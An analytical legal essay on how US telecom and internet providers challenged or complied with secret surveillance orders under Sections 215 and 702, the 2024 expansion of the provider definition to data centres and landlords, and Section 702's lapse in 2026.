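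The carriers had an obvious reason to question the orders, because a federal law on stored communications barred them from giving customer records to the government except in listed ways, and Section 215 was not on the list. The government first drew the court's attention to this problem in an application in late 2008, more than two years into the programme. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Supplemental Opinion* (2008), the judge resolved it by pointing to national security letters, which let the FBI demand some of the same records on the word of its own officials. He reasoned that it would be odd if Congress had allowed that but forbidden disclosure under a judge's order. That argument is sensible, but a carrier could have answered that Congress had provided for the letters and not for Section 215.

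The judges did some of the questioning themselves. In a second letter to the committee, in October 2013, Walton reported that the court's inquiries had led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of the matters it received that summer. This shows more scrutiny than the court's approval rate of over 99 per cent suggests. But the 24.4 per cent figure measures how often judges improved the government's applications, and a judge who asks the government for more information still hears only the government's side.

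### Sprint's unfiled petition

Walton and Eagan counted only filed petitions, so they left out a dispute between Sprint and the Justice Department that The Washington Post's *U.S. revealed secret legal basis for NSA program to Sprint, documents show* (2014) made public. Early in 2009 Sprint received an order for all its customers' call records. Its executives met Justice Department officials several times that summer and autumn to ask how a law about relevant records could require a company to hand over every record it had. The answers did not satisfy them, and their lawyer, Michael Sussmann, drafted a long petition, but Sprint never filed it.

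Shortly before Sprint was due to file, the intelligence agencies' top lawyer, Robert Litt, pressed officials to show the company the court's reasoning. On 8 January 2010 Judge John Bates agreed to unseal several rulings and applications so that Sprint could read them. The same day he extended Sprint's deadline from 19 January to 1 February, after the company and the government told him in a *Joint Motion for Enlargement of Time* (2010) that they had "mutual interests in avoiding litigation". The most important document was a 2004 ruling on data about who was emailing whom, in which Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly accepted that the government could collect a great mass of records to find the few that mattered. Sprint read the material, dropped its challenge and kept supplying the records.

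By threatening to file a petition, Sprint got to see secret documents supporting the government's case, which Yahoo had not achieved through litigation. But the judges who issued the rulings had heard no opposing argument, and because Sprint did not file, none of them had to consider Sussmann's. The other carriers could not learn from the episode. When it became public, Jameel Jaffer of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called it part of an "almost complete failure of the telecoms to protect their subscribers' interests". According to a US official, Sprint had thought Eagan's statement unfair because the company had questioned the programme, though it had not formally opposed it.

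### The petition of January 2014

On 16 December 2013 Richard Leon, a federal district judge in Washington, ruled in a suit by telephone customers that the programme probably violated the Fourth Amendment. He suspended his order while the government appealed. Five weeks later a carrier petitioned the surveillance court. Officials have not named the carrier, but Courthouse News, following The Washington Post, identifies it as Verizon.

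The company's *Petition* (2014) was cautious. It asked the court to "vacate, modify, or reaffirm" the latest order, so it presented a ruling against the company as an acceptable outcome. It requested neither a hearing nor a suspension of the order, and promised that the company would keep complying. It stated that the company had always acted in good faith and that the statute therefore protected it from liability. It explained that Leon's opinion was the first to question the validity of such an order. The company had seen the surveillance court's reasoning only in publicly released opinions, because carriers ordinarily received only the secondary orders.

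Judge Rosemary Collyer found the next day that the petition was not frivolous, and on 20 March she rejected it in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Opinion and Order* (2014). She first held that the carrier could rely on its customers' rights, for the same reasons as in Yahoo's case. This extended the most useful ruling Yahoo had won, which applied to directives, to orders for business records.

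On the Fourth Amendment, Leon had given four reasons for not following *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). The police in *Smith* had spent thirteen days recording the numbers one suspect dialled, whereas the NSA kept five years of everybody's call records. The telephone companies now worked with the government continuously rather than answering an occasional request. Technology let officials store and search the records in ways nobody could have imagined in 1979. And people used their phones so much more that the records revealed far more about their lives.

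Collyer replied that most of this concerned what the government did with the records after it had them. Under *Smith*, a caller who shares a number with the telephone company gives up any expectation of privacy in it, whatever happens to it next. The size of the database did not matter either, since Fourth Amendment rights belong to individuals, and combining the records of millions of people who have no claim does not create one. She also thought that the several months of bank records in *Miller* probably revealed more about a person than the call records did.

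The reply about size is convincing, but the one about individuals is less so, because five years of one person's calls can reveal a lot even if the NSA has no one else's. Collyer had good grounds for saying that only the Supreme Court could abandon *Smith*. When that Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter* four years later, it was concerned about how much location records reveal as they accumulate, which is close to Leon's last point.

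Collyer's ruling came 57 days after the petition and eight days before the order expired. The company had supplied records throughout.

### Customers win on a point the carrier conceded

In June 2013 the press published a secondary order to Verizon that Edward Snowden had leaked. Within a week the ACLU, a Verizon customer, sued the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, in *ACLU v. Clapper*. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty*, the ACLU could cite an order that covered its own calls.

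A district judge ruled for the government, but on 7 May 2015 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned his decision. The government had argued that by letting carriers challenge orders, Congress had barred their customers from doing so. The appeals judges rejected this argument and held that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. Eagan had reasoned that every record was relevant because analysts could not know in advance which ones would lead to a terrorist. The Second Circuit answered that the statute required relevance to an actual investigation, and that the government was instead building a store of records for investigations it might open later.

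Eagan had also relied on Congress's decision to renew Section 215 in 2011, after members had been able to read a classified report on the programme. The Second Circuit would not infer from the renewal that Congress had approved a secret interpretation of the law. Her argument seems weak on this point, because she thought it unnecessary to ask how many members had read the report, and those who had could not debate it in public.

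The carrier in 2014 had conceded this issue. Collyer recorded that it did not dispute that the order met the statute's requirements, so she considered only whether the order was constitutional. If the carrier had contested the issue, it might well have lost, since several of her colleagues had already adopted the broad reading of "relevant". But it would have had a right to appeal to the Court of Review, which never got the chance to rule on the question.

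Although the customers won, the Second Circuit let the collection continue because Section 215 was due to expire within weeks. Congress replaced the programme in June 2015 with a narrower one under the USA FREEDOM Act, and a surveillance court judge who disagreed with the Second Circuit let the old one run during the changeover. Bulk collection ended on 29 November, as EPIC noted the next day. Meanwhile, the government was still arguing in a parallel suit that customers "can only speculate" about whether their own carriers had taken part, and EFF assembled its list of carriers to answer that argument.

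### An unnamed company refuses in 2014

Walton's statement that nobody had challenged a Section 702 directive was soon outdated. In 2014 an internet company refused to comply with new directives, and the government asked the surveillance court to compel it. The public learned of this only in 2017, when a freedom-of-information suit produced the court's opinion, as the ACLU's *This Secret Court Opinion Reveals Mystery Tech Firm Challenged NSA Surveillance Order* describes. Redactions hide the company's name and the kind of data at issue.

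The company seems to have objected to an expansion of the surveillance. On emptywheel's reading, the documents may bear on whether officials can collect from accounts they know Americans might be using and remove the Americans' messages afterwards. The company wanted the government to get a warrant, according to The Daily Beast's *Mystery Company Told NSA Spies*. The court ordered the company to comply.

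Before that, the company had asked to see earlier secret opinions. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court refused, finding that they would be of little help to the company and that Section 702 provided "no mechanism" for a recipient to seek classified material. Sprint had received such opinions in 2010, when the government hoped to avoid a lawsuit, but in 2014 the lawsuit had already begun and the company received none. A provider's access to the relevant opinions therefore depended largely on whether officials found it useful to share them.

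### Counting the challenges

National security letters should be counted too, because the FBI uses them to demand customer records in secret. Unlike Section 215 orders, they don't need a judge's prior approval, and recipients can contest them in ordinary federal courts. The table lists the main publicly known challenges, excluding suits that were only about a company's right to publish figures.

| Year begun | Company | Demand | Result |
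|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Calyx, a small internet provider | National security letter | FBI withdrew the demand |
| 2005 | Library Connection, a group of Connecticut libraries | National security letter | FBI withdrew the demand |
| 2007 | Internet Archive | National security letter | FBI withdrew the demand |
| 2007 | Yahoo | Protect America Act directives | Company lost |
| 2011 | Credo Mobile, later joined by Cloudflare | National security letters | Trial judge struck down the law in 2013; appeals court upheld an amended version in 2017 |
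| 2013 | Google | National security letters | Judge ordered compliance with most |
| 2013 | Microsoft | National security letter | FBI withdrew the demand |
| 2014 | Carrier, reportedly Verizon | Section 215 order | Company lost |
| 2014 | Unnamed internet company | Section 702 directives | Company lost |
| 2022 | Unnamed company | Section 702 directive | Company won |

Providers received far more demands than they are known to have contested. At one renewal every 90 days, the surveillance court would have approved the call-records programme about 39 times between May 2006 and November 2015, and in 2009 the renewals came faster than that. If three carriers received orders each time, there would have been more than a hundred orders, and only one petition against them is known. The Justice Department's Inspector General counted 143,074 requests made through national security letters between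 2003 and 2005. Two recipients are publicly known to have contested letters from those years, or about one for every 70,000 requests. The rate per letter was somewhat higher, because one letter could contain several requests.

There is no such figure for Section 702, because the government publishes how many people it targets but not how many directives it issues. The number of challenges is also uncertain. Walton's letter is good evidence up to July 2013, since he could see the court's own files. For later years, the count depends on what officials release by choice or because of a lawsuit, and the 2014 refusal stayed secret for three years. Disputes that end in a conversation, as Sprint's did, may never become public. Even the public cases are easy to miscount. The Daily Beast described Yahoo's as the only other confirmed case of a provider resisting the NSA, which omits the carrier's petition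 unless "resisting" excludes a company that complied throughout.

### Reading the silence

Cost explains less here than it did for Yahoo. A carrier could petition while continuing to comply, as the company did in 2014, so it would have to pay lawyers but wouldn't risk a fine. It might have worried about its relations with the government, a large customer and also a regulator, but nothing in the released papers shows that it did. Harley Geiger, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told VentureBeat that Sprint had been in a "lose-lose situation".

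Immunity mattered to the carriers, since the 2014 petition mentions it. But it cannot fully explain why they complied, because it removes a reason to object without giving a company a reason to stay quiet. Yahoo and the unnamed internet company also had immunity, and they refused to comply.

The best-supported explanation is that the carriers believed the law was settled. Sprint stopped when it saw the rulings, and the 2014 petitioner said its doubts arose entirely from Leon's opinion. Most carriers, though, had not seen the court's reasoning and took a judge's signature on the order to be enough. This was reasonable for a company, but it meant that the carriers were relying on the court to check the government while Eagan was counting the carriers' right to object among the safeguards.

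In *Clapper v. Amnesty*, Justice Alito pointed to providers as a route to review, but here customers sued first, after a leak, and their success before Leon prompted the carrier to act. Publicity also prompted other companies to act. Within two weeks of the first leaks, Google and Microsoft both asked the surveillance court for permission to publish how many orders they received, which would help their reputations, but they did not contest the orders themselves.

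Some carriers may have agreed with the programme. It had been running for more than four years before the court first approved it, and a company that had helped without a court order was unlikely to object once it received one. A company that argued Section 215 did not cover the records might also have drawn attention to its own actions before 2006.

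## An unnamed provider wins in 2023 and Congress widens the law in 2024

In 2022 a company defeated a Section 702 directive in court, which no other provider is publicly known to have done. Unlike Yahoo, which had argued that the surveillance violated its customers' constitutional rights, this company argued only that, for one of its services, it was not an "electronic communication service provider", the only kind of company that could receive a directive. The surveillance court agreed, and the Court of Review upheld the decision in 2023 after the government appealed. Congress changed the definition of that term in April 2024.

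The case became public on 23 August 2023, when officials released both rulings with the company's name, the service and most of the dates blacked out. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order and Related 2023 Opinion* (2023) gives the outcome but does not describe the service.

### One directive, two services

The directive rested on three certifications that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved on 21 April 2022. Judge Rudolph Contreras wrote in the court's opinion that the company offered more than one kind of service. The company admitted that it was an electronic communication service provider for some of its services and accepted the directive for those, but it petitioned the court about the rest. Contreras found the petition serious enough for full review, read arguments from both sides, held a hearing and ruled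 within the 30 days that Congress allowed.

The company saw more of the secret record than Yahoo had. The government had given it a redacted copy of the April opinion approving the certifications. When the company asked for more, Contreras ordered the government to respond, and the government handed over further passages. The company cited a footnote in which the court had described providers as giving the help they could give "because of their operation as" electronic communication service providers. The footnote supported the company's view that a directive reached only the services that made it such a provider.

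The provider also had less need for secret information, because the dispute depended on what its own service did. It filed a sworn description of the service, and the government did not contest the facts. Timing was less of a problem too. The government said that it "might in the future" select accounts associated with part of the provider's business, so the provider may have raised some of its objection before any collection from those accounts began. One of Yahoo's arguments had failed because it came too early, but a judge can decide whether a company fits a definition without waiting to see how officials use their power over it.

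Contreras chose not to appoint an outside adviser, although the case raised a new question of law. He considered the company's lawyers fully capable, and one of them was apparently on the court's own list of advisers. He added that it would not have been practical for an adviser to take part within the 30-day deadline. The deadline protects a provider from a long wait under a doubtful order, but it can also keep out the adviser whom Congress provided for hard cases. That did little harm here because the company was well represented, but a smaller company might not be.

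Contreras first had to decide whether to apply the definition to the company as a whole or to each of its services. If one covered service made the whole company a provider, officials could demand help with everything else it sold. He considered each service separately, because courts had long read the main part of the definition that way. A firm that runs an email system is an electronic communication service when it carries email, but not necessarily when it sells something else. The Court of Review took the same approach. ZwillGen's *FISC-R Rules that Unnamed Company Is Not Subject to FISA Section 702* (2023) describes this as the important point for other technology companies, since many sell a mixture of services, only some of which would meet the definition.

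### The ability to send and receive

At the time, the definition had five parts: telecommunications carriers, providers of an "electronic communication service", providers of a "remote computing service" (computer storage or processing offered to the public), a catch-all category, and the officers, employees and agents of any of these businesses. The government did not claim that the company was a carrier or provided a remote computing service, so it had to show that the company provided an electronic communication service or fell within the catch-all.

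An electronic communication service is one that gives its users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications". Contreras thought it practically certain that the case involved communications in this legal sense, but he still had to decide whether it was the company's service that enabled its customers to send and receive them.

He compared it with services that courts had found to fit the definition, including connecting people to the internet, routing internet traffic, letting members of a social network exchange messages, and storing messages until their recipients collected them. He found that the company had "a much more limited role". A mobile phone was a closer comparison. Nobody can send a text message without a device, but courts had mostly held that making the phone does not amount to providing the messaging service.

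The government relied on cases with looser language. One involved Royal Caribbean, a cruise line that gave passengers Wi-Fi internet access, and another involved an organisation that ran a communication system for its employees. Contreras replied that these cases "do not do the work the government asks of them". The distinction seems sound, because the cruise line and the employer each operated a network or system through which people sent messages.

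He found support in related federal statutes, which require electronic communication service providers to report child sexual abuse images, allow them to disclose messages when somebody's life is in danger, and let them authorise otherwise criminal access to stored messages. Redactions hide the end of his reasoning, but he presumably meant that a company that cannot see its customers' messages could hardly do these things.

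### What counts as access

The catch-all covered "any other communication service provider who has access to wire or electronic communications", whether in transit or in storage. Contreras held that the company was not a communication service provider and did not have access to such communications.

Contreras said the company was not an "other communication service provider", because general words at the end of a list usually take their meaning from the specific words before them. If someone is asked to buy "apples, pears and other food" for a fruit bowl, "other food" means other fruit. The earlier items were all particular kinds of communication or computing services, so a business in the catch-all had to provide a communication service in some similar way. The word "other" still had to add something, or Congress would have had no reason to include it. Contreras gave the example of a company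 that sells storage or processing to selected customers. It would fall outside the remote computing category, which covers only services to the public, but probably inside the catch-all.

The argument about "access" was harder. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a federal anti-hacking law, the Supreme Court had given the word its technical meaning of entering a computer system or part of one, such as a file or database. Here the government argued for the ordinary meaning. Under that meaning, a technician who has a key to a server room but no password has access to the machines and perhaps to whatever is on them. Under the technical meaning, he doesn't have access to anything stored there until he can log in.

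Contreras had some sympathy with the government on the meaning of "access". A criminal law naturally punishes people who enter a computer, not those who merely could, but people also say that a colleague has access to a database he has never opened. Contreras decided that he did not need to settle the word's full meaning, because the company lacked access under either reading, for reasons that remain secret.

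The Court of Review went further than Contreras, who had decided one company's case and left the word's meaning open. According to ZwillGen, the court adopted the technical meaning, and its ruling about the catch-all rested mainly on the company's lack of sufficient access. That was a worse result for the government than the one it had appealed, because every provider could now cite a higher court's test.

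Both courts also noticed that Congress had used broader language elsewhere, so it evidently knew how to write a broad duty when it wanted one. The examples are redacted, but ZwillGen suggests they are the older parts of FISA, under which a judge can order any "specified person" to give technical help. One good reason for the difference, though it does not appear in the published rulings, is that judges do not approve individual targets under Section 702, so a narrow list of possible helpers was one of the few outside limits on officials.

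### Leaving the gap to Congress

Finally, the government argued that it needed the help to obtain "critical foreign intelligence". Contreras wrote that he did not take this lightly but could not let it change the statute's meaning. If the government wanted directives to reach further, he wrote, "its recourse is with Congress".

Judges David Sentelle, Stephen Higginson and Robert Miller gave much the same answer on appeal. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they said Congress could update FISA to suit the modern structure of the internet. They also observed that Section 702 was due for renewal that year, as emptywheel noted in *FISC Rules that [Redacted] Is Not Subject to FISA 702*, so the government had an early opportunity to ask Congress for the change.

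This was a proper division of labour, because the definition determines which private businesses officials may secretly compel to assist them, and an elected legislature is a better place to decide that than a closed courtroom. But the advantage depends on open debate, and most of the public would not know what kind of business Congress was debating.

Contreras modified the directive rather than cancelling it. He removed the requirement to help where the company was not acting as an electronic communication service provider, and affirmed the rest. The company still had to supply information that would help officials determine whether the modified directive covered a particular account. Once officials had published the rulings, other companies that sold the same service could cite them.

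### The service behind the redactions

The redactions obscured what the dispute was about. Soon after the release, the blog emptywheel suggested that it might involve encrypted messages the provider could not read, because both courts focused so heavily on access and Contreras had cited cases about phones. Some of the blog's readers suggested that the provider was Apple.

A different answer emerged while Congress was debating the 2024 law. NCJA's *Privacy Advocates Dispute Data Center Provision in Wiretap Bill* summarises a New York Times report in which unnamed sources said that the company had objected on behalf of a data centre service. The judges had found that such a service did not itself let its users send or receive messages. In December 2024, Nextgov/FCW's *Congress approves 2025 NDAA with important cyber provisions* described it as widely believed that Congress had changed the law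 to cover data centres.

No official has confirmed this, and the later reports may all go back to the same few people. But it fits the published text at least as well as encryption does. A building that houses other people's servers is like a phone in the way that mattered to Contreras, because messages depend on it but someone else provides the messaging. It fits Congress's remedy even better, because Congress extended the definition to businesses with access to *equipment*.

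If the reports are right, the only company known to have successfully challenged a directive belongs to an industry that governments would rely on for compute reporting. However, a reporting law would not have to use the definition that allowed the company to win.

### Two texts compared

The House Intelligence Committee approved a new definition on 7 December 2023, fifteen weeks after the rulings became public. Its bill rewrote the catch-all to include "any service provider" with access to communications or to the equipment that carries or stores them, and made no exceptions. ZwillGen's *House Intelligence Committee FISA "Reform" Bill* (2023) warned the next day that this would cover data centres, business landlords, shared offices and hotels.

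Congress enacted a somewhat different version on 20 April 2024. U.S. Congress' *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024) renewed Section 702 for two years, added rules for FBI searches of the collected data, and expanded the definition of foreign intelligence to include the international trade in drugs that cause overdose deaths. Section 25, the last section, changed the definition of a provider. It kept the old catch-all category and added another.

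| | Before April 2024 | From April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses in the catch-all | "any other communication service provider" | The same, plus "any other service provider" |
| What the business has access to | Communications in transit or in storage | For the added category, equipment that carries or stores communications, or "may be used" to |
| Exclusions | None | For the added category, businesses that serve "primarily" as public accommodation, dwellings, community facilities or food service establishments |
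| Connected people | Officers, employees and agents | Officers, employees, custodians and agents |

The changes removed the grounds on which the company had won. It had won partly because it provided no communication service and could not get into its customers' communications. The new category does not require a communication service, and access to the equipment is enough. A technician with a key but no password has that access under any reading of the term. The equipment does not have to be carrying messages, so an idle server or a spare cable would qualify.

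The omission of the word "communication" is easy to overlook. The Congressional Research Service's 2025 overview of the Act at one point describes the added category as "a communication service provider" with access to equipment, although Congress had decided not to limit the category to communication service providers. The overview gives the right wording later.

Congress did not define "custodian" in section 25. The word normally means someone who looks after a thing, but the Act includes it in a list of people connected with a company, and so refers to the custodian *of an entity*. ZwillGen thought it might cover outside firms that supply a provider with equipment, storage or cleaning. A judge might read it more narrowly, as covering only people who hold a provider's equipment or data on its behalf.

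Congress also copied the wider definition into the immunity statute, so a data centre that complied with a directive would have the same protection from customers' lawsuits as a telephone company. It added the surveillance court and the Court of Review to a federal statute on criminal contempt, which could make defying them more serious, and required a yearly count of how often they used their contempt powers.

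### A data centre, an office tower and a hotel

A colocation data centre rents out floor space, power and cooling, and its customers install their own servers. Under the old text, the government probably could not issue a directive to a company that did only this. Its customers communicated using their own machines and the carriers whose cables entered the building. The company sold neither storage nor processing, so it was not a remote computing service, and its staff could unplug a server but not log in to it. If it also sold internet connections, it would have been covered for that service, because the courts considered each service separately. Under the new text it is plainly covered, because it provides a service, has access to the equipment and fits none of the exclusions.

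The 2024 text brought in companies that house machines belonging to someone else. It made much less difference to a cloud operator that owns its servers and rents them to the public, because the definition already covered storage and processing for the public. Contreras thought that the old catch-all would probably also cover a firm that sold these services only to selected customers.

An office landlord is a more difficult case. ZwillGen imagined a large American company renting space in One Vanderbilt, a Manhattan tower where tenants connect to the internet through a communications centre in the building. One of the company's directors lives abroad, and officials want his messages. They send a directive to the tower's owner rather than to the company, and the owner lets them divert the company's traffic to government equipment, which scans all of it for the director's messages. Under the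 old text, the landlord could have answered that it rented out offices and provided no communication service, as long as it did not run a network for its tenants.

Under the 2024 definition, the landlord would have to argue about the words "any other service provider". It could use Contreras's method to argue that these words follow a list of communication and computing businesses, and so cover only similar businesses. That argument is weaker because Congress did more than add equipment to the old phrase. It also left out "communication" and excluded homes and restaurants, which would not need excluding if the category contained only communication and computing firms. Legislators sometimes write unnecessary exceptions to reassure people, and a sympathetic judge might read these that way. Still, the landlord would probably lose, since office blocks are not on the list of exclusions.

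Hotels are on the list, but their position may have changed least. The committee's bill of December 2023 would have covered them. The enacted text excludes any business that serves primarily as a "public accommodation facility", which PolicyRisk, in an unofficial summary of the law, renders as lodging. Officials therefore cannot send a hotel a directive merely because it has network equipment in its basement. But the exclusion applies only to the new category. A hotel that offers Wi-Fi lets its guests send and receive messages, as the cruise line did, so it may well have been an electronic communication service provider all along. In *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP Provision Narrowed but Remains Classified*, the civil liberties group Restore the Fourth blames the 2024 Act for drawing in businesses that provide Wi-Fi to their customers. For many of them, the problem more likely comes from the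 older wording, which the exclusions do not affect.

### A promise of narrow use

The government's supporters called section 25 a repair. On 2 May 2024 Mark Warner, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, entered the committee's account of it in the Congressional Record. The *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024) described a "technical modification" that addressed changes in technology since 2008 and closed an intelligence gap left by the two court rulings. The committee said that officials still could not target anyone inside the United States, that Congress intended the new definition to be used "exclusively" for the type of service at issue in the litigation, and that the number of companies involved was "extremely small".

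In a letter of 18 April, two days before the Act became law, the Justice Department had committed to giving Congress a classified list of the companies. According to the committee, the department also committed to reporting every six months on how it applied the definition.

There is a fair case for widening the definition. The courts had found a gap in the statute and invited Congress to fix it. If foreigners abroad were using a service that the definition missed, it would be odd to leave them out of reach because of a drafting choice made sixteen years earlier. The point about targets is also correct, and ZwillGen said that it had never claimed otherwise. Its concern was with Americans who write to a target. It pointed to Upstream surveillance, which collected about 85.3 million internet transactions a year as of 2021, with an unknown but probably large share involving Americans. However,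 that figure measures the existing programme and does not indicate how much the wider definition would add.

The critics' better argument is that the law's wording is broader than its purpose. ZwillGen observed that the committee's bill dropped "communication" from the definition, and said that supporters would have had a stronger case if they had restored the word, which they did not do. Two years later, Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, was still testifying to Congress that the Act let the government compel help from a "dizzying range" of companies and organisations.

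Secrecy is the most likely reason Congress wrote the law so much more broadly than it needed to. Naming the service in the statute would have shown foreign targets what to avoid, so Congress passed a description broad enough to hide it. That may be a real intelligence benefit, though it was smaller after the press had reported on data centres. As a result, every other business that fits the description must rely on officials' restraint.

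An office landlord who received a directive could show the surveillance court the administration's letter and the committee's statement, but neither would be strong support. A letter from one administration does not obviously bind the next. The committee's statement came twelve days after the Act became law and gave the understanding of one committee in one chamber, so it is weak evidence of what Congress as a whole had enacted. The court would also start with the text, as Contreras had. Since judges had refused to read the old wording more broadly to meet the government's needs, they would have equal reason not to narrow the new wording because of the government's promises.

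The landlord could still bring a constitutional claim on its tenants' behalf because of Yahoo's earlier challenge. But it would have lost the objection that had worked, which could succeed without access to classified evidence. So Congress increased the number of businesses that might go to court while taking away their best argument. Many of the newly covered businesses would also be less able to bring a challenge, since few cleaning firms, for example, employ a lawyer with a security clearance.

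Commercial pressure would give a data centre more reason to lobby for a narrower law than to challenge a directive in court. ZwillGen expected American data centres and landlords to lose business to foreign rivals if customers feared that the government could reach their communications. That fear would come from the published statute, and a data centre, like Yahoo before it, could not tell its customers that it was fighting a directive in a secret court.

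### The limit that Congress did not enact

Warner had promised such a law, and his committee said it would use the next annual intelligence bill to limit the definition to the services at issue in the litigation. The resulting proposal, section 1202, was more careful than the Act it was meant to correct. Restore the Fourth published the proposal's full text.

Officials could have sent a directive to a newly covered provider or to a custodian only if the recipient supplied "the type of service at issue in the covered opinions". Because those opinions were the two redacted rulings, the public could have read the limit without learning what it allowed. Restore the Fourth called this a dangerous precedent, objecting that people should be able to know from a published law who has to help with surveillance.

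The proposal would have helped providers more than the objection implies, though the objection is strong in principle. A directive would have had to include a summary of the service in the two rulings. A data centre or landlord would then have known the secret limit and could have argued to the court that it fell outside that limit.

The proposal would also have let the surveillance court review individual directives that nobody had challenged, which Section 702 did not otherwise provide for. Officials would have had to send each such directive to the court within seven days and, before collection began, describe the equipment, the kind of access and the help required. The court would have had ten days to say whether it would examine the directive, and 30 more to affirm, modify or set it aside. It could have declined, and collection could apparently have started in the meantime. Even so,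 the proposal would have helped when providers stayed silent, as they had with the call-records orders, which went years without a formal challenge. Congress would also have received the directives, along with quarterly figures in unclassified form.

The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported in 2024 that the Senate's version of the bill would have changed the definition, but the final text did not. Lawmakers disagreed over whether to make the change, according to Nextgov/FCW, and in December Congress passed the yearly defence bill without it. Kia Hamadanchy of the ACLU called the failure disappointing after the promises senators made in April. The Cato Institute's *Nonexistent FISA Fix* blames surveillance supporters in the Senate, who it says had campaigned against Warner's proposal behind the scenes for months.

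The broad definition became law with its four exclusions but without the restriction to one type of service. In July 2025, the Congressional Research Service still described the expanded definition as current.

### Attempts to narrow the definition in 2026

The approaching expiry of Section 702 gave critics another chance to change the law. U.S. Congress' *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), a bill published by Senator Ron Wyden, would have repealed the expanded definition and restored the old limit on who must help. It would also have put demands for technical assistance under the surveillance court's supervision, to address what officials could make those companies or people do.

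Other members tried a more gradual approach. A second bill, S. 3893, would have let the 2024 changes expire and restricted the directives that could be sent to newly covered providers. Representative Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, proposed the same two measures in April in *Amendment to H.R. 8035* (Biggs, 2026), as part of a wider plan that included a ban on searching for Americans' communications without a warrant. Combining the measures makes sense if the expiry date is some way off, because the restrictions would limit how the broad definition could be used until the old one returned.

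None of these proposals had become law when Section 702 lapsed in June 2026. Congress had still not passed a renewal by early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). By then the argument was mostly about whether to attach a renewal to the defence bill and whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, describes a warrant requirement as a long-standing goal of the reformers. A warrant rule would govern what officials do with messages after collecting them. It would not change how the 2024 definition applies to data centres and landlords, and a renewal that simply revived the old text would restore that broad definition.

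## The 2026 lapse of Section 702 and the threat to stop complying

Section 702 ended at midnight on Friday 12 June 2026 because Congress could not agree on how to extend it. Congress had already postponed the repeal twice that spring, first to 30 April and then to 12 June (U.S. Congress, 2026), while members argued over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages. According to NPR's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, members seemed to be moving towards a three-year extension with moderate reforms and no warrant rule. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, as acting Director of National Intelligence, one of the two officials who issue directives. Democrats accused Pulte of using his housing post to go after Trump's opponents, and refused to renew the law while he was the choice. On 11 June the House rejected an extension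 by 218 votes to 198. The opponents included 19 conservatives, who voted no for very different reasons (McKinnon, 2026, *Spy Power Extension Fails as Conservatives Demand Privacy Reforms*). Members then left Washington for a recess.

The surveillance continued because the surveillance court had approved the yearly certifications on 17 March, and the directives based on them remained in force after the law lapsed. The court's March ruling is secret. According to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden backed the last postponement only after the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed to press for the ruling's release. They asked officials to publish it within 15 days. Officials had not done so by early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

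### What outlived the statute

Congress planned for a lapse when it first passed Section 702. Under the transition rules in the *FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (U.S. Congress, 2008), any order, authorisation or directive made under title VII, the part of FISA that contained Section 702, "shall continue in effect until the date of the expiration" of that order, authorisation or directive. Title VII also continues to apply to a surviving directive until the directive expires or a court enters final judgment in any litigation about it, whichever is later. A provider can therefore still petition against a directive, the government can still file a motion to compel, and the broad 2024 definition of a provider still determines who must help.

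Under a separate clause, companies' immunity from customers' lawsuits "shall continue to apply with respect to any directive" issued under Section 702. Congress put no end date on this clause, so a company should remain protected for the help it gave under a directive even after the directive expires. The second layer of immunity, under which the Attorney General can have a customer's suit dismissed, is in another title of FISA that the repeal did not change.

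The Brennan Center says collection ends on 17 March 2027, a year after the court's approval. Representative Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, gave the same date. The date follows from the one-year limit on approvals, but nobody outside government can check it against the order.

It is less clear whether officials could send a *new* directive after 12 June. They probably could, since Congress preserved the authorisation as well as the directives and kept title VII in force for that authorisation, but Congress did not say so explicitly. A data centre that received its first directive in September would therefore have a better argument against complying than a telephone company that had been complying since March.

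### Would companies go on complying?

Senator Mark Warner, by then the Intelligence Committee's vice chairman, called the companies' cooperation after the lapse "a high-risk proposition". In CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction*, he recalled that in 2024, when the law came close to expiring, a couple of major companies had threatened to stop participating. "I think they don't mind participating as long as they get indemnification," he said. Warner seems to have meant immunity from lawsuits, rather than having someone else cover the companies' losses. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) points out that federal law lets customers sue a provider that improperly discloses their messages or records, so a company without immunity could face such suits.

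Representative Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, also raised the possibility of refusals. He called the lapse "uncharted territory" and warned that the government's database would become increasingly out of date, which would happen only if collection stopped or slowed.

Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, had the more modest worry that some providers might insist on a court order specifically compelling them, or might "slow walk" requests (Reilly and Tiron, 2026, *World Cup, America 250 face new risk with spy law lapse*). He told NPR that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but complained that Congress had accepted a risk it could have reduced to zero, in a summer when the country was hosting the World Cup and celebrating its 250th anniversary.

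Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center thought the danger that providers would stop complying was largely a myth. The center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) argues that companies have "zero incentive to stop cooperating". The transition rules preserve both the duty to help, so refusing would risk heavy fines, and the immunity, so complying carries no risk of a lawsuit. The surveillance court also enforced a directive against Yahoo after the earlier statute lapsed in 2008.

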